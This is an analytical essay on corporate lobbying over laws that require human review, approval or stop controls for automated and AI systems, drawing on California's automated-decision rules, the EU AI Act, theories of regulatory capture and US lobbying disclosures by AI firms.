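# Industry lobbying on rules that limit AI autonomy, and what the public record shows about regulatory capture

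## Rules that limit machine autonomy, and the records of lobbying on them

Some laws restrict what a computer system may decide or do without a person. Firms that build and use such systems lobby over these laws, often over a few words. In November 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, proposed rules for technology that helps to decide who gets a job or a loan. The draft covered software that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a manager treats as a key factor. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), whose members account for about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, objected. In *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a letter with a marked-up draft attached, CalChamber's lawyers asked the agency to cover only "solely automated" technology. The agency did not adopt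 that phrase, but it changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace", which it defined as making a decision without human involvement. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* attributes the change to public comments that favoured a narrower definition.

The California text is an autonomy-limiting rule, a legal requirement that restricts what an automated system may decide or do unless a person reviews or approves the decision or action, is present, or can stop the system. Lobbying on such rules raises the question of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests.

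### Five forms of the rule

Autonomy-limiting rules take five forms, which differ mainly in when a person has to act.

- Human decision or approval. The system may propose, but a person must confirm. The European Union's AI Act has such a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.
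- A right to human review or to opt out. The system may decide, and the person affected can demand a human afterwards or refuse the machine beforehand. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises a law of this kind. When an automated system contributes to an adverse decision on, say, housing or insurance, the consumer may request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".
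- A power to stop. The system may run, but a person must be able to halt it. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires a stop button, or a similar procedure, that brings a high-risk system to rest in a safe state.
- A human operator in attendance. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require a trained safety operator aboard heavy driverless trucks. The governor vetoed it.
- Registration, testing or inspection before use. New York City forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has recently tested them for bias.

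The last form is a borderline case under the definition, because people check the system before it acts and may play no part afterwards. It also shows how much depends on who decides whether a rule applies. The civil-liberties group CDT (2025) cited a study of 391 New York employers in which researchers found bias audits for only 5%. An outsider cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer has no such tool, has decided the rule doesn't cover its tool, or is breaking the law.

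### What the rules cost, and which objections hold

Each of these forms reduces what a firm gains by automating. The most obvious cost is labour. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out long tasks, reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Neither a firm nor a regulator can therefore work out the cost of review from a system's accuracy.

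Review also takes time, which matters most in businesses that depend on speed, such as automated trading. It brings liability too. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together* that an AI system has no legal personality, so a human overseer gives the law someone to hold responsible. When a rule also requires firms to explain decisions, they fear having to disclose trade secrets. CalChamber raised this objection to the California draft, and the agency later allowed businesses to omit trade secrets from their explanations.

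Nobody has a good figure for the total. The CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the cost of the final California package at $4.8 billion over ten years, across 52,326 businesses, and the benefits at $282 billion. But the package also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and the benefits come largely from a fall in crime, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*, so neither figure is an estimate for human review alone. CMC (2024), an analysis that CalChamber relied on, argued that the agency had counted the paperwork but missed the larger burden on operating costs and productivity, which CMC conceded is hard to quantify. The National Law Review reported the agency's own projection that the narrower draft would cut the cost of the automated-decision provisions by 83%, which is a better guide to what a definition is worth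 to firms.

Some of the industry's objections are sound. The California draft excluded calculators and spreadsheets only if nobody used them to facilitate a decision, and CalChamber fairly called this circular. NetChoice (2025), a trade association of internet companies, called the definition "catastrophically unsophisticated". CalChamber gave a weaker example of overreach, software that spots a missing item in a benefits application. The draft's "key factor" test would probably not have covered such software.

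A more serious objection is that approval and review protect people only if the human reviewer notices when the machine is wrong, and there is long-standing evidence that reviewers often do not. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) recounts Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people with the monitoring work they are worst at. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files, some with an algorithmic risk score and some without. The score did not make decisions more accurate. Participants anchored on it, and racial disparities widened in some conditions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study that found the same pattern with current AI. In that study, 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. They felt confident while missing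 silent defects, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence about the particular fault.

Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list causes including tiredness, workload, training and screen design. The maker of a system controls the screen design, and the organisation that uses the system controls the workload and training, but the AI Act expressly requires only the maker to make overseers aware of the bias. Enforcement is even harder because a single bad decision rarely proves that the reviewer deferred to the machine, and many questions, such as whether a shortlist was fair, have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of the opposite error, in which reviewers trained to distrust the machine overrule it when it is right.

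Better review is possible. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites an experiment in which reviewers relied less on the machine's advice when they had to commit to a decision before seeing it, though they also liked and trusted such designs less. The evidence therefore counts much less against review by people with time, information and a reason to disagree than against nominal review. It applies to some of the other forms more than others. A stop button is useless if the person beside it has not noticed the fault, whereas testing before use does not depend on anyone's vigilance during operation.

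Firms can cite these findings to argue that a mandatory reviewer adds cost without safety. But the findings do more to weaken another industry argument, CalChamber's claim that a decision is by definition not automated if a human can overturn it. Greenlining (2025), an advocacy group that works on racial equity, objected that California's revised definition would exempt any process with "the bare minimum of human involvement". If reviewers tend to follow the machine, Greenlining's argument is stronger, since many decisions that a machine makes in practice would escape the rule. The CPPA partly addressed the objection by counting reviewers as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result.

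### How a rule comes into being

In the United States, a rule can begin in a legislature or in an agency. A legislature amends a bill in committee and on the floor, and the president or governor then signs or vetoes it. This can happen quickly, as with Colorado's 2026 bill, which the state's General Assembly lists as introduced on 1 May, amended six times, and signed on 14 May. Federal law can also override state law (preemption), so a firm that loses at the state level may try again at the federal level.

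Agencies fill in the detail of statutes through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a draft with its reasons, takes written comments from anyone, and must answer the significant objections before it adopts a final text, though it may also withdraw the draft. In California, the CPPA opened its consultation on 22 November 2024 and extended it to 19 February 2025 after wildfires in Los Angeles. It published a revised text on 9 May, took comments on the revisions until 2 June, and adopted the rules on 24 July. A separate state office then reviews whether the agency has stayed within the law. Firms therefore had two formal chances to argue for different wording, and the agency had to explain every change it made.

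The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each decide on their own amendments. Negotiators from all three then agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council vote on it.

A law's duties can begin to apply years after it enters into force, so lobbyists can also try to change the start date. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Heuking (2026) records that Parliament voted on 16 June to postpone them. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Standards bodies write the technical specifications for how firms comply, so influence over a duty can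 continue after lawmakers settle its wording.

### What each record can prove

Lobbying leaves several kinds of public record, and each answers only part of the question of who changed what.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US lobbying report (quarterly) | A client or firm raised a named bill or topic with federal officials, and its total spending | Which side it took, and what it spent on that topic |
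| EU Transparency Register entry | An organisation lobbies EU institutions, the files it follows and its approximate budget | What it asked for |
| Consultation submission | An organisation's public position, sometimes down to the wording | Whether any official acted on it |
| Meeting log | Who met whom, when and on what subject | What they said |
| Documents released on request | Private demands and officials' reactions | Whatever the authority withheld or nobody wrote down |
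| Successive drafts | When the wording changed, and in which direction | Why it changed |
| Statement of reasons or veto message | The official reason for a decision | Who supplied the reason, and whether it was the decisive one |

Drafts are the easiest of these records to read too much into. Laux and Ruschemeier traced automation bias through the history of the AI Act and found a passage from the European Parliament that cited experiments on human over-reliance. The final recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, contain no such passage, and the legislative history does not explain why the Act names only this bias. A reader who knew only that the passage had been removed could attribute the removal to lobbying without evidence. Colorado's bill history has the same limit, since it lists the date of each amendment but not who wanted it.

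The California change is unusually well documented. CalChamber requested it in February, the narrower text followed in May, and in June BSA, the software industry's association, thanked the agency for the new definition and urged the agency to keep it. The agency credited public comments for the change. Industry was not the only source of pressure. Members of the state legislature sent the agency their concerns in a *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), and the governor wrote to welcome the board's decision to narrow the rules. One board member, Alastair Mactaggart, had said at a meeting on 8 November 2024, two weeks before the consultation opened, that consumers should not need an opt-out where a human is materially involved. The record supports the claim that industry asked for a narrower rule and got one, but it does not show that the agency would have kept the broader rule if industry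 had not asked.

The public record also includes requests that regulators refused. In its table of replies, the CPPA rejected a comment that the revised definition was still too broad. It also rejected a comment from the other side that deleting the term "artificial intelligence" had created a loophole.

### How the cases were chosen

The cases come from privacy, finance, driverless vehicles and AI law. Each has either a change of text traceable between versions or a documented refusal to make a change that industry wanted. Applying Daniel Carpenter's test for capture requires records like these, because the test calls for a stated public interest, a shift away from it toward industry, and industry action that plausibly caused the shift. The section includes refusals so that it does not cover only industry victories.

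Choosing cases this way creates a bias that careful reading of the documents cannot remove. Lobbying that stops a rule before anyone drafts it leaves no text to compare, and it may be the most effective kind. The cases also omit conversations that officials never logged and rules that nobody fought over. They overrepresent open disputes in places with good disclosure laws, especially California and Brussels. They can show how industry pressure works on a rule once a draft exists, but they can't be used to estimate how often that pressure succeeds.

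## What regulatory capture means and how it can be shown

Capture is only one of many reasons a rule can move toward what an industry wants. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses the term only when the industry steers regulation intentionally and repeatedly. This definition covers statutes, agency rules and enforcement, but does not specify how the industry steers them. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have proposed several mechanisms, and where to look for evidence depends on the mechanism.

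### Small groups with large stakes

Most later work starts from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments, unlike firms, can compel people, and an industry may use that power to get a subsidy, fix prices or hold back a rival product. Stigler thought that industries typically seek control over who may enter the market, since newcomers would take a share of any subsidy and a licensing rule keeps them out. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In return for regulation, the industry gives political parties votes and resources. Voters rarely resist, because they must choose representatives who decide on everything at once, and learning about any one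 rule takes more effort than the rule is worth to them.

Suppose a rule would require a person to check every automated refusal of a loan, which would cost 20 lenders $5 million a year each, or $100 million in all. Without the checks, each of ten million borrowers has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a wrongful refusal that would cost them $20,000. The checks would remove that risk, so the rule would be worth $20 a year to each borrower and $200 million a year to all of them, twice what it would cost the lenders.

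Suppose that a $1 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 30 percentage points. Counting only one year, the campaign is worth $1.5 million to a single lender (30% of $5 million), so one lender would gain even by paying for all of it. Blocking the campaign is worth $6 to a borrower. About 167,000 borrowers would have to give the full $6 to match the lenders' budget, and each would do better to let the others pay. The people with the most reason to fight the campaign are those whom a machine will wrongly refuse, but they don't yet know who they are.

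The firms in this example want to escape a rule, but Stigler was more interested in firms that want one. The same reasoning applies to them. A compulsory audit at a fixed price is a small expense for a large lender but may ruin a start-up, so the large lender has a reason to support it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses this reasoning to oppose new laws written specifically for AI, arguing that the largest technology companies would shape them.

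Stigler's own evidence was thin. His best case was the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where more farmers owned trucks, where railway hauls were longer and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. That rule looks written for railways, but officials who wanted to protect the roads would also have set looser limits where the roads were better. His second test, on occupational licensing, gave mostly insignificant results, which he blamed partly on crude data. ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes his statistics as the most basic regressions, without robustness checks.

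In 1976 another Chicago economist, Sam Peltzman, dropped the assumption that the industry wins outright. In Peltzman's model a regulator wants political support, which comes from both the industry and voters. Each further concession to the industry gains less support from it than the one before and loses more from voters. The regulator therefore stops conceding when the next concession would lose as much support as it gained. The model predicts a compromise, so the regulator in the loan example might keep human checks for mortgages and drop them for credit cards. It also predicts that the compromise will shift when voters start to care more, for instance after a scandal.

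Peltzman later wrote that Stigler's theory fits trucking and licensing but has difficulty explaining "social regulation", the environmental and similar rules that were spreading when Stigler published (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Most rules that limit AI autonomy are social regulation, since they protect people from harm rather than set prices or ration licences. Stigler's account of unequal stakes readily applies to them, but his claim that industries seek out their own regulation needs new evidence in each case.

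### Information, status and public attention

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in a 1991 article on the politics of government decision-making, argued that an industry's power comes from what it alone knows. Their model has a firm, an agency and a legislature. The firm knows its own costs, the agency sometimes discovers them, and the legislature depends on the agency's report. Suppose human review costs a lender $2 million but the lender claims it costs $5 million. If the legislature would compensate the lender for the higher figure, the lender gains $3 million, and it would give the agency up to that much in favours or future jobs to keep quiet. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting what it finds, or by designing the rule so that the firm gains less from hiding its costs. If the firm had no private information, it would have nothing to gain from the agency's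 silence. The theory therefore predicts the most capture where only the firm can measure the relevant facts. The cost of human review is a good candidate, because it can't be inferred from a system's accuracy.

A regulator can also have too much information, a problem the legal scholar Wendy Wagner named "information capture" in 2010. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes it as interest groups exploiting the legal requirement that agencies consider every submission by inundating them with complex material. Where this happens, one would expect long technical filings from firms and few replies from groups that lack the staff to read them. The term now commonly covers influence through withheld information as well as through excess, but the remedies differ, because a duty to disclose helps with secrecy and makes flooding worse.

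In Kwak's own theory, regulators may adopt an industry's view because of who holds it, without any bribes, threats or secrets. ProMarket quotes the three routes he identified: regulators favour positions that come from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher social or intellectual status, and people in their social networks. He offered this as a partial explanation of why US financial regulators loosened so many rules before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. In one episode, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed in 2003 to free them from more state laws through preemption. It received over 2,700 letters, and the great majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The agency adjusted some details but kept the core of the plan.

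In that episode, an agency sided with banks against most of the people who wrote to it, but that can't prove that status or friendship was the reason. Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes the difficulty of proof in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them and there is little data on matters such as whose children go to school together.

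The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business influence depends on how closely the public follows an issue. His 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* compares fights over the rules for company takeovers in Europe and Japan. Few voters follow such questions, so politicians leave them to specialists, and managers usually prevail because they have the expertise. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians can win votes by taking it up, and expertise counts for less. On this view, business is more likely to get its way on the wording of a definition in an agency's draft than in a televised argument over driverless trucks.

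These theories are compatible, and a single rule may fit several of them. Anyone alleging capture can therefore nearly always find a mechanism to match the outcome, so the standard of proof matters more than the choice of theory.

### Degrees of capture and the three-part test

Carpenter and Moss distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good a rule does, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement. In the loan example, the original rule produces $200 million of benefits for $100 million of costs. If lenders obtain an exemption for small loans that leaves $90 million of benefits and $50 million of costs, the public is still $40 million ahead, so any capture is weak. If a lender can instead satisfy the rule by having an employee glance at each refusal,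 benefits might fall to $20 million while paperwork still costs $40 million, and the capture would be strong. The distinction depends on the result for the public, not the regulator's motive, so even a rule written entirely to please an industry can be weakly captured if it still leaves the public better off. Carpenter and Moss suspect that most, perhaps all, regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

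The scale compares a rule with no rule, so it cannot be used to grade lobbying that eliminates a rule. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases where firms get rules removed or weakened, leaving regulation less strict than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. They count some uses of preemption as plausible examples, including the rulings by which two federal banking agencies displaced state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. Stigler's followers often recommend deregulation as the cure for capture, but where firms have lobbied to weaken a rule, deregulation gives them more of what they asked for. Carpenter and Moss add that weakening by a legislature is less likely to count as capture than weakening by an agency, because voters can judge legislators in repeated elections.

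Each part of their test for capture is demanding. A claim of capture must rest on an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn. Policy must have shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. The industry must also have acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter and Moss mention two possible definitions, the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, but do not choose between them. Kwak shows that the problem arises even in banking. A crash does not prove that the policy before it was bad, and before 2007 there were respectable arguments that freer banks would make credit cheaper. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* notes that scholars have not found an objective way to identify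 capture because the usual definitions contain a value judgment. A workable benchmark is the purpose written into a statute, or the reasons an agency publishes with its first draft. These are on paper before the fight over the final wording, although lobbyists may have helped to shape the purpose too.

Showing that a rule suits the industry is much easier, but it proves little. Stigler recommended inferring a law's true aim from its effects. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A rule may match an industry's wishes for several innocent reasons. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, lists ordinary representation, a reasonable decision to give weight to certain features of firms, and coincidence between the industry's interests and the public's. An official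 may also have made a mistake that happened to help the industry.

Two examples from Carpenter and Moss show how readily scholars have overlooked such explanations. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms no longer wanted changes to the federal limits on cotton dust, and inferred that the firms valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia or public support for the limits would also explain why the firms did not ask for changes. A century earlier, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it created would come to share the railways' point of view. Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since, but it is evidence only of what one well-connected lawyer expected the commission to do.

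The three-part test is so strict that almost no case passes it. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may lead them to miss real cases, but they think finding capture where there is none is the more common error. In their view, even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest American case, falls short because it is still hard to prove that the airlines' own actions caused the policy. The test also detects some kinds of influence more easily than others. A lobbyist who sends in replacement wording leaves a document, while a regulator who has absorbed an industry's outlook through years of social contact leaves no record, and the test would count that influence only if firms had set out to cultivate it. When a case fails the test, it often means only that nobody has proved capture, so capture may still have occurred. Reporting which of the three parts the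 evidence supports is therefore more informative than giving a single verdict.

### What studies of influence have found

Researchers have had more success with a narrower question, whether lobbying changes outcomes at all. In their 2006 article *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on some 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters asked for with how the text changed between draft and final rule. Agencies moved toward what business commenters wanted, but not detectably toward what other groups wanted. The effect was stronger when a larger share of the comments came from business. This is broader evidence of a shift toward industry than a case study of one rule can provide, but it does not show whether the public lost by the shift. Some business comments correct real errors, as CalChamber's complaint about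 calculators and spreadsheets did.

A more recent study by Love seems to point the other way. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. The binding text did not change in roughly two thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love concludes that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy.

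The finding is a warning against treating a mention in an agency's reasons as a sign of influence, but it does not overturn Yackee and Yackee's result. Love's figure counts citations, so it gives a decisive change to a definition the same weight as a trivial one. Some commenters also want the text left unchanged, as BSA did when it urged the California agency to keep its narrowed definition. Neither study can detect influence that firms exerted before the agency published its draft.

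For their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues drew a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington, interviewed the people involved, and followed the issues for about four years. Policy did not change at all on most of these issues, and the resources of the competing sides only weakly predicted the outcome. One reason is that wealthy groups often face other wealthy groups, or share a side with poor ones. Another is that existing policy already reflects the advantages wealthy groups had in the past, so they mainly need to defend it, which is easier than changing it.

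The second reason makes the result less reassuring. Businesses can have a great deal of power even if money is only weakly linked to policy change, provided they mostly want policy to stay the same. Before a rule limiting AI autonomy exists, delay suits firms because they may automate as they like, but once the rule is in force, they must assemble a majority to remove it.

### Two studies of AI policy

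Research on capture in AI policy is recent and relies on people's accounts of influence. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees worked in the United States, four interviews were with people in EU or UK civil society, and no interviewee worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

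| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems and solutions get discussed) | 15 |
| Advocacy (meetings, events, lobbying) | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Information management (chiefly withholding) | 9 |
| Status of company executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
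| Information overload | 1 |

The interviewees' answers fit some of the theories better than others. Withholding information, which is close to Laffont and Tirole's mechanism, came up in nine interviews, while Wagner's flood of information came up in only one. Tran and colleagues also found little sign of flooding in federal consultations on AI, where business commenters cited less evidence than others did. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to hold back competitors, as in Stigler's account of barriers to entry. One of them thought the idea irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars. Another reasoned that AI companies had yet to commercialise their products successfully, which is no longer true. Most interviewees were worried about weak rules or none, which is corrosive capture. This counts against Dickinson's assumption that large firms will want AI-specific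 laws for protection.

The counts record what informed outsiders noticed, partly with the help of a prepared list, but not how much any channel changed a rule. A channel that works best unseen will have a low count. The interviews are better at showing how a channel works. One interviewee said that companies prefer to argue over technical details because officials are outmatched from the start in such arguments. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their answers also illustrated the trouble with the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test. When asked what regulation of such systems should achieve, they gave 14 different goals, and only preventing harm had wide support, in 15 of the interviews.

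*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of corporate capture in 100 news articles, using 27 patterns drawn from earlier literature and media reports. The articles were published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common kinds were attempts to control the narrative, above all the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", the paper's term for violations or contentious readings of existing law on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

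The catalogue is useful because it shows how varied the tactics are, and because other researchers can apply its categories to other material. The total of 249 is less informative. It depends on what journalists chose to report during weeks when lobbying was itself news, and without a comparison with quieter periods or other industries, nobody can tell whether it is high. The coding also groups together very different acts, such as a chief executive saying that a rule will slow innovation, which may be right, and a company breaching copyright law, which does not in itself change any regulation. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, many of the instances are evidence that firms acted, but few could show on their own that policy shifted as a result. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the team cannot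 draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, though the attempts seem to hint at one.

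## What lobbying reports and public comments on AI contain

Most estimates of the AI industry's influence in Washington are based on quarterly lobbying reports and public comments on agencies' draft rules. Only the comments contain arguments, so the reports are little help in tracing a change in a rule's wording.

### The US lobbying report, field by field

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government to file quarterly reports. A company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying expense, while an outside lobbying firm files a separate report for each client and states the income it received. Each report contains a single total, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Filers that report expenses can choose among three accounting methods. Two follow tax law and include some state-level lobbying that the third leaves out, so two companies' totals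 may not cover the same activities.

The rest of the form is organised by subject. The filer picks general codes from a list, such as CPI for the computer industry or DEF for defence, and describes the specific issues under each in its own words. It then names the chambers of Congress and the agencies its lobbyists contacted, and lists the lobbyists with any government posts they used to hold.

The form does not break down spending by issue. A company that spent $2 million and listed 25 issues may have spent nearly all of it on one of them. Filers also do not have to state whether they supported or opposed a bill, which provisions they cared about, or what wording they proposed.

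A filing by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how much a lobbying report can leave open. The company signed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter on 20 July. It had spent $1.97 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). The report has seven subject codes. Anthropic listed the same 25 issues under two of them, the computer industry and science and technology, so a report's length is a poor guide to how many issues the lobbying covered. Many entries name a bill and add a stock phrase. The entry for the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, for instance, adds only "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence".

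The entry closest to autonomy-limiting rules reads "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". That could refer to a person supervising an AI system, the government supervising AI companies, or congressional inquiries into either. No entry mentions human review, a power to stop a system, or AI agents. The report therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic lobbied on an autonomy-limiting rule, or on which side. Anthropic's entry for the AI OVERWATCH Act concerns export controls and distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, although the bill's title suggests a law about supervision.

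Anthropic's first-quarter filing, in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), has 16 entries under the computer industry and none on oversight. In the second quarter the company added an entry on oversight, dropped one on "User Wellbeing", and added the Commerce and Treasury departments to the offices it contacted. The oversight entry may reflect a new concern or a new label for an old one. The earlier filing also shows that three of the seven lobbyists had held posts in Congress or the executive branch, one as a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. The company left the column for past government posts blank in the second quarter, so anyone who read only the later report would not see this.

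Both filings include an entry on military procurement and "Acceptable Use Policy". Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) recounts the dispute behind that entry, a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon over red lines for the use of the company's technology in classified settings. Readers need the news coverage to understand the entry.

OpenAI disclosed even less. Its report for the last quarter of 2025, in the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), describes its computer-industry lobbying in one line: "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The line doesn't mention AI agents, which the company was already selling. For the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI disclosed much the same topics plus privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

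Some filers are more specific. Truthout found that Shield AI, a defence company that makes self-piloting aircraft, listed "autonomy technology for maneuver policies" among its lobbying issues. The entry shows that the company lobbied about machine autonomy, but not whether it wanted fewer restrictions or clearer ones.

### What the totals are worth

Lobbying spending by the AI developers has risen fast from a low base. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and OpenAI spent $560,000, according to Fortune (2026). Both have since passed $1 million a quarter, though Meta still spends far more than either.

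| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 61% on a year earlier and 23% on the previous quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

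Analysts get different totals from the same filings. Axios put Google's first-quarter spending at $2.9 million, while Fortune put its parent company, Alphabet, at $4.13 million, because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries. POGO's totals also differ from those in Stan's article. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' totals in Stan's article add up to only $4.42 million. POGO probably counted something more, perhaps fees that outside lobbying firms reported. Its percentages are therefore safer to use than a comparison between its $7.5 million and another source's total.

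Estimates for AI lobbying as a whole are weaker still, since filers don't report how much they spent on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, cited a later analysis by the same organisation that found more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on the year. But that rise implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million reported as a record. The two analyses therefore can't have used the same method, and joining them into one trend would exaggerate the growth. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) avoids this problem by counting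 lobbying on any subject by 11 technology companies and their trade associations, which came to $20 million in the first quarter of 2026.

AI lobbying can be measured by the number of lobbyists as well as by spending. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched lobbying reports from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, data centres, and a few related terms. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists had at least one such mention. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Because one lobbyist may work for many clients, the report also counted pairings of a lobbyist with a client, which rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

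The method can both overstate and understate AI lobbying. A lobbyist who raised AI once, in connection with a defence budget, counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that they miss lobbyists who used other words, such as "energy infrastructure" for data centres. The search would find a truck maker lobbying on driverless vehicles but could miss a lender lobbying on automated credit decisions. Part of the growth may also come from clients starting to call ordinary software AI.

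Companies and their trade associations accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the remaining 1,094. Truthout reports a similar imbalance in spending on national security work, where defence firms may spend millions a year while groups concerned with AI risk or civil rights typically spend in the low six figures.

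Tanglis and O'Grady go further and blame the surge in lobbyists for the lack of federal AI regulation, but their data can't establish that. Baumgartner and his colleagues found that most issues before Congress produce no policy change within a few years, and some of the corporate lobbyists worked for companies that wanted AI rules.

### The European register

The EU Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. An organisation updates its entry once a year, so the entry doesn't show spending in the weeks around a vote. The entry gives the organisation's lobbying costs as a range, the number of people involved, and the EU laws and policies it tracks. Like organisations that file lobbying reports in the US, the organisation does not have to divide its costs among those laws and policies or state a position on any of them.

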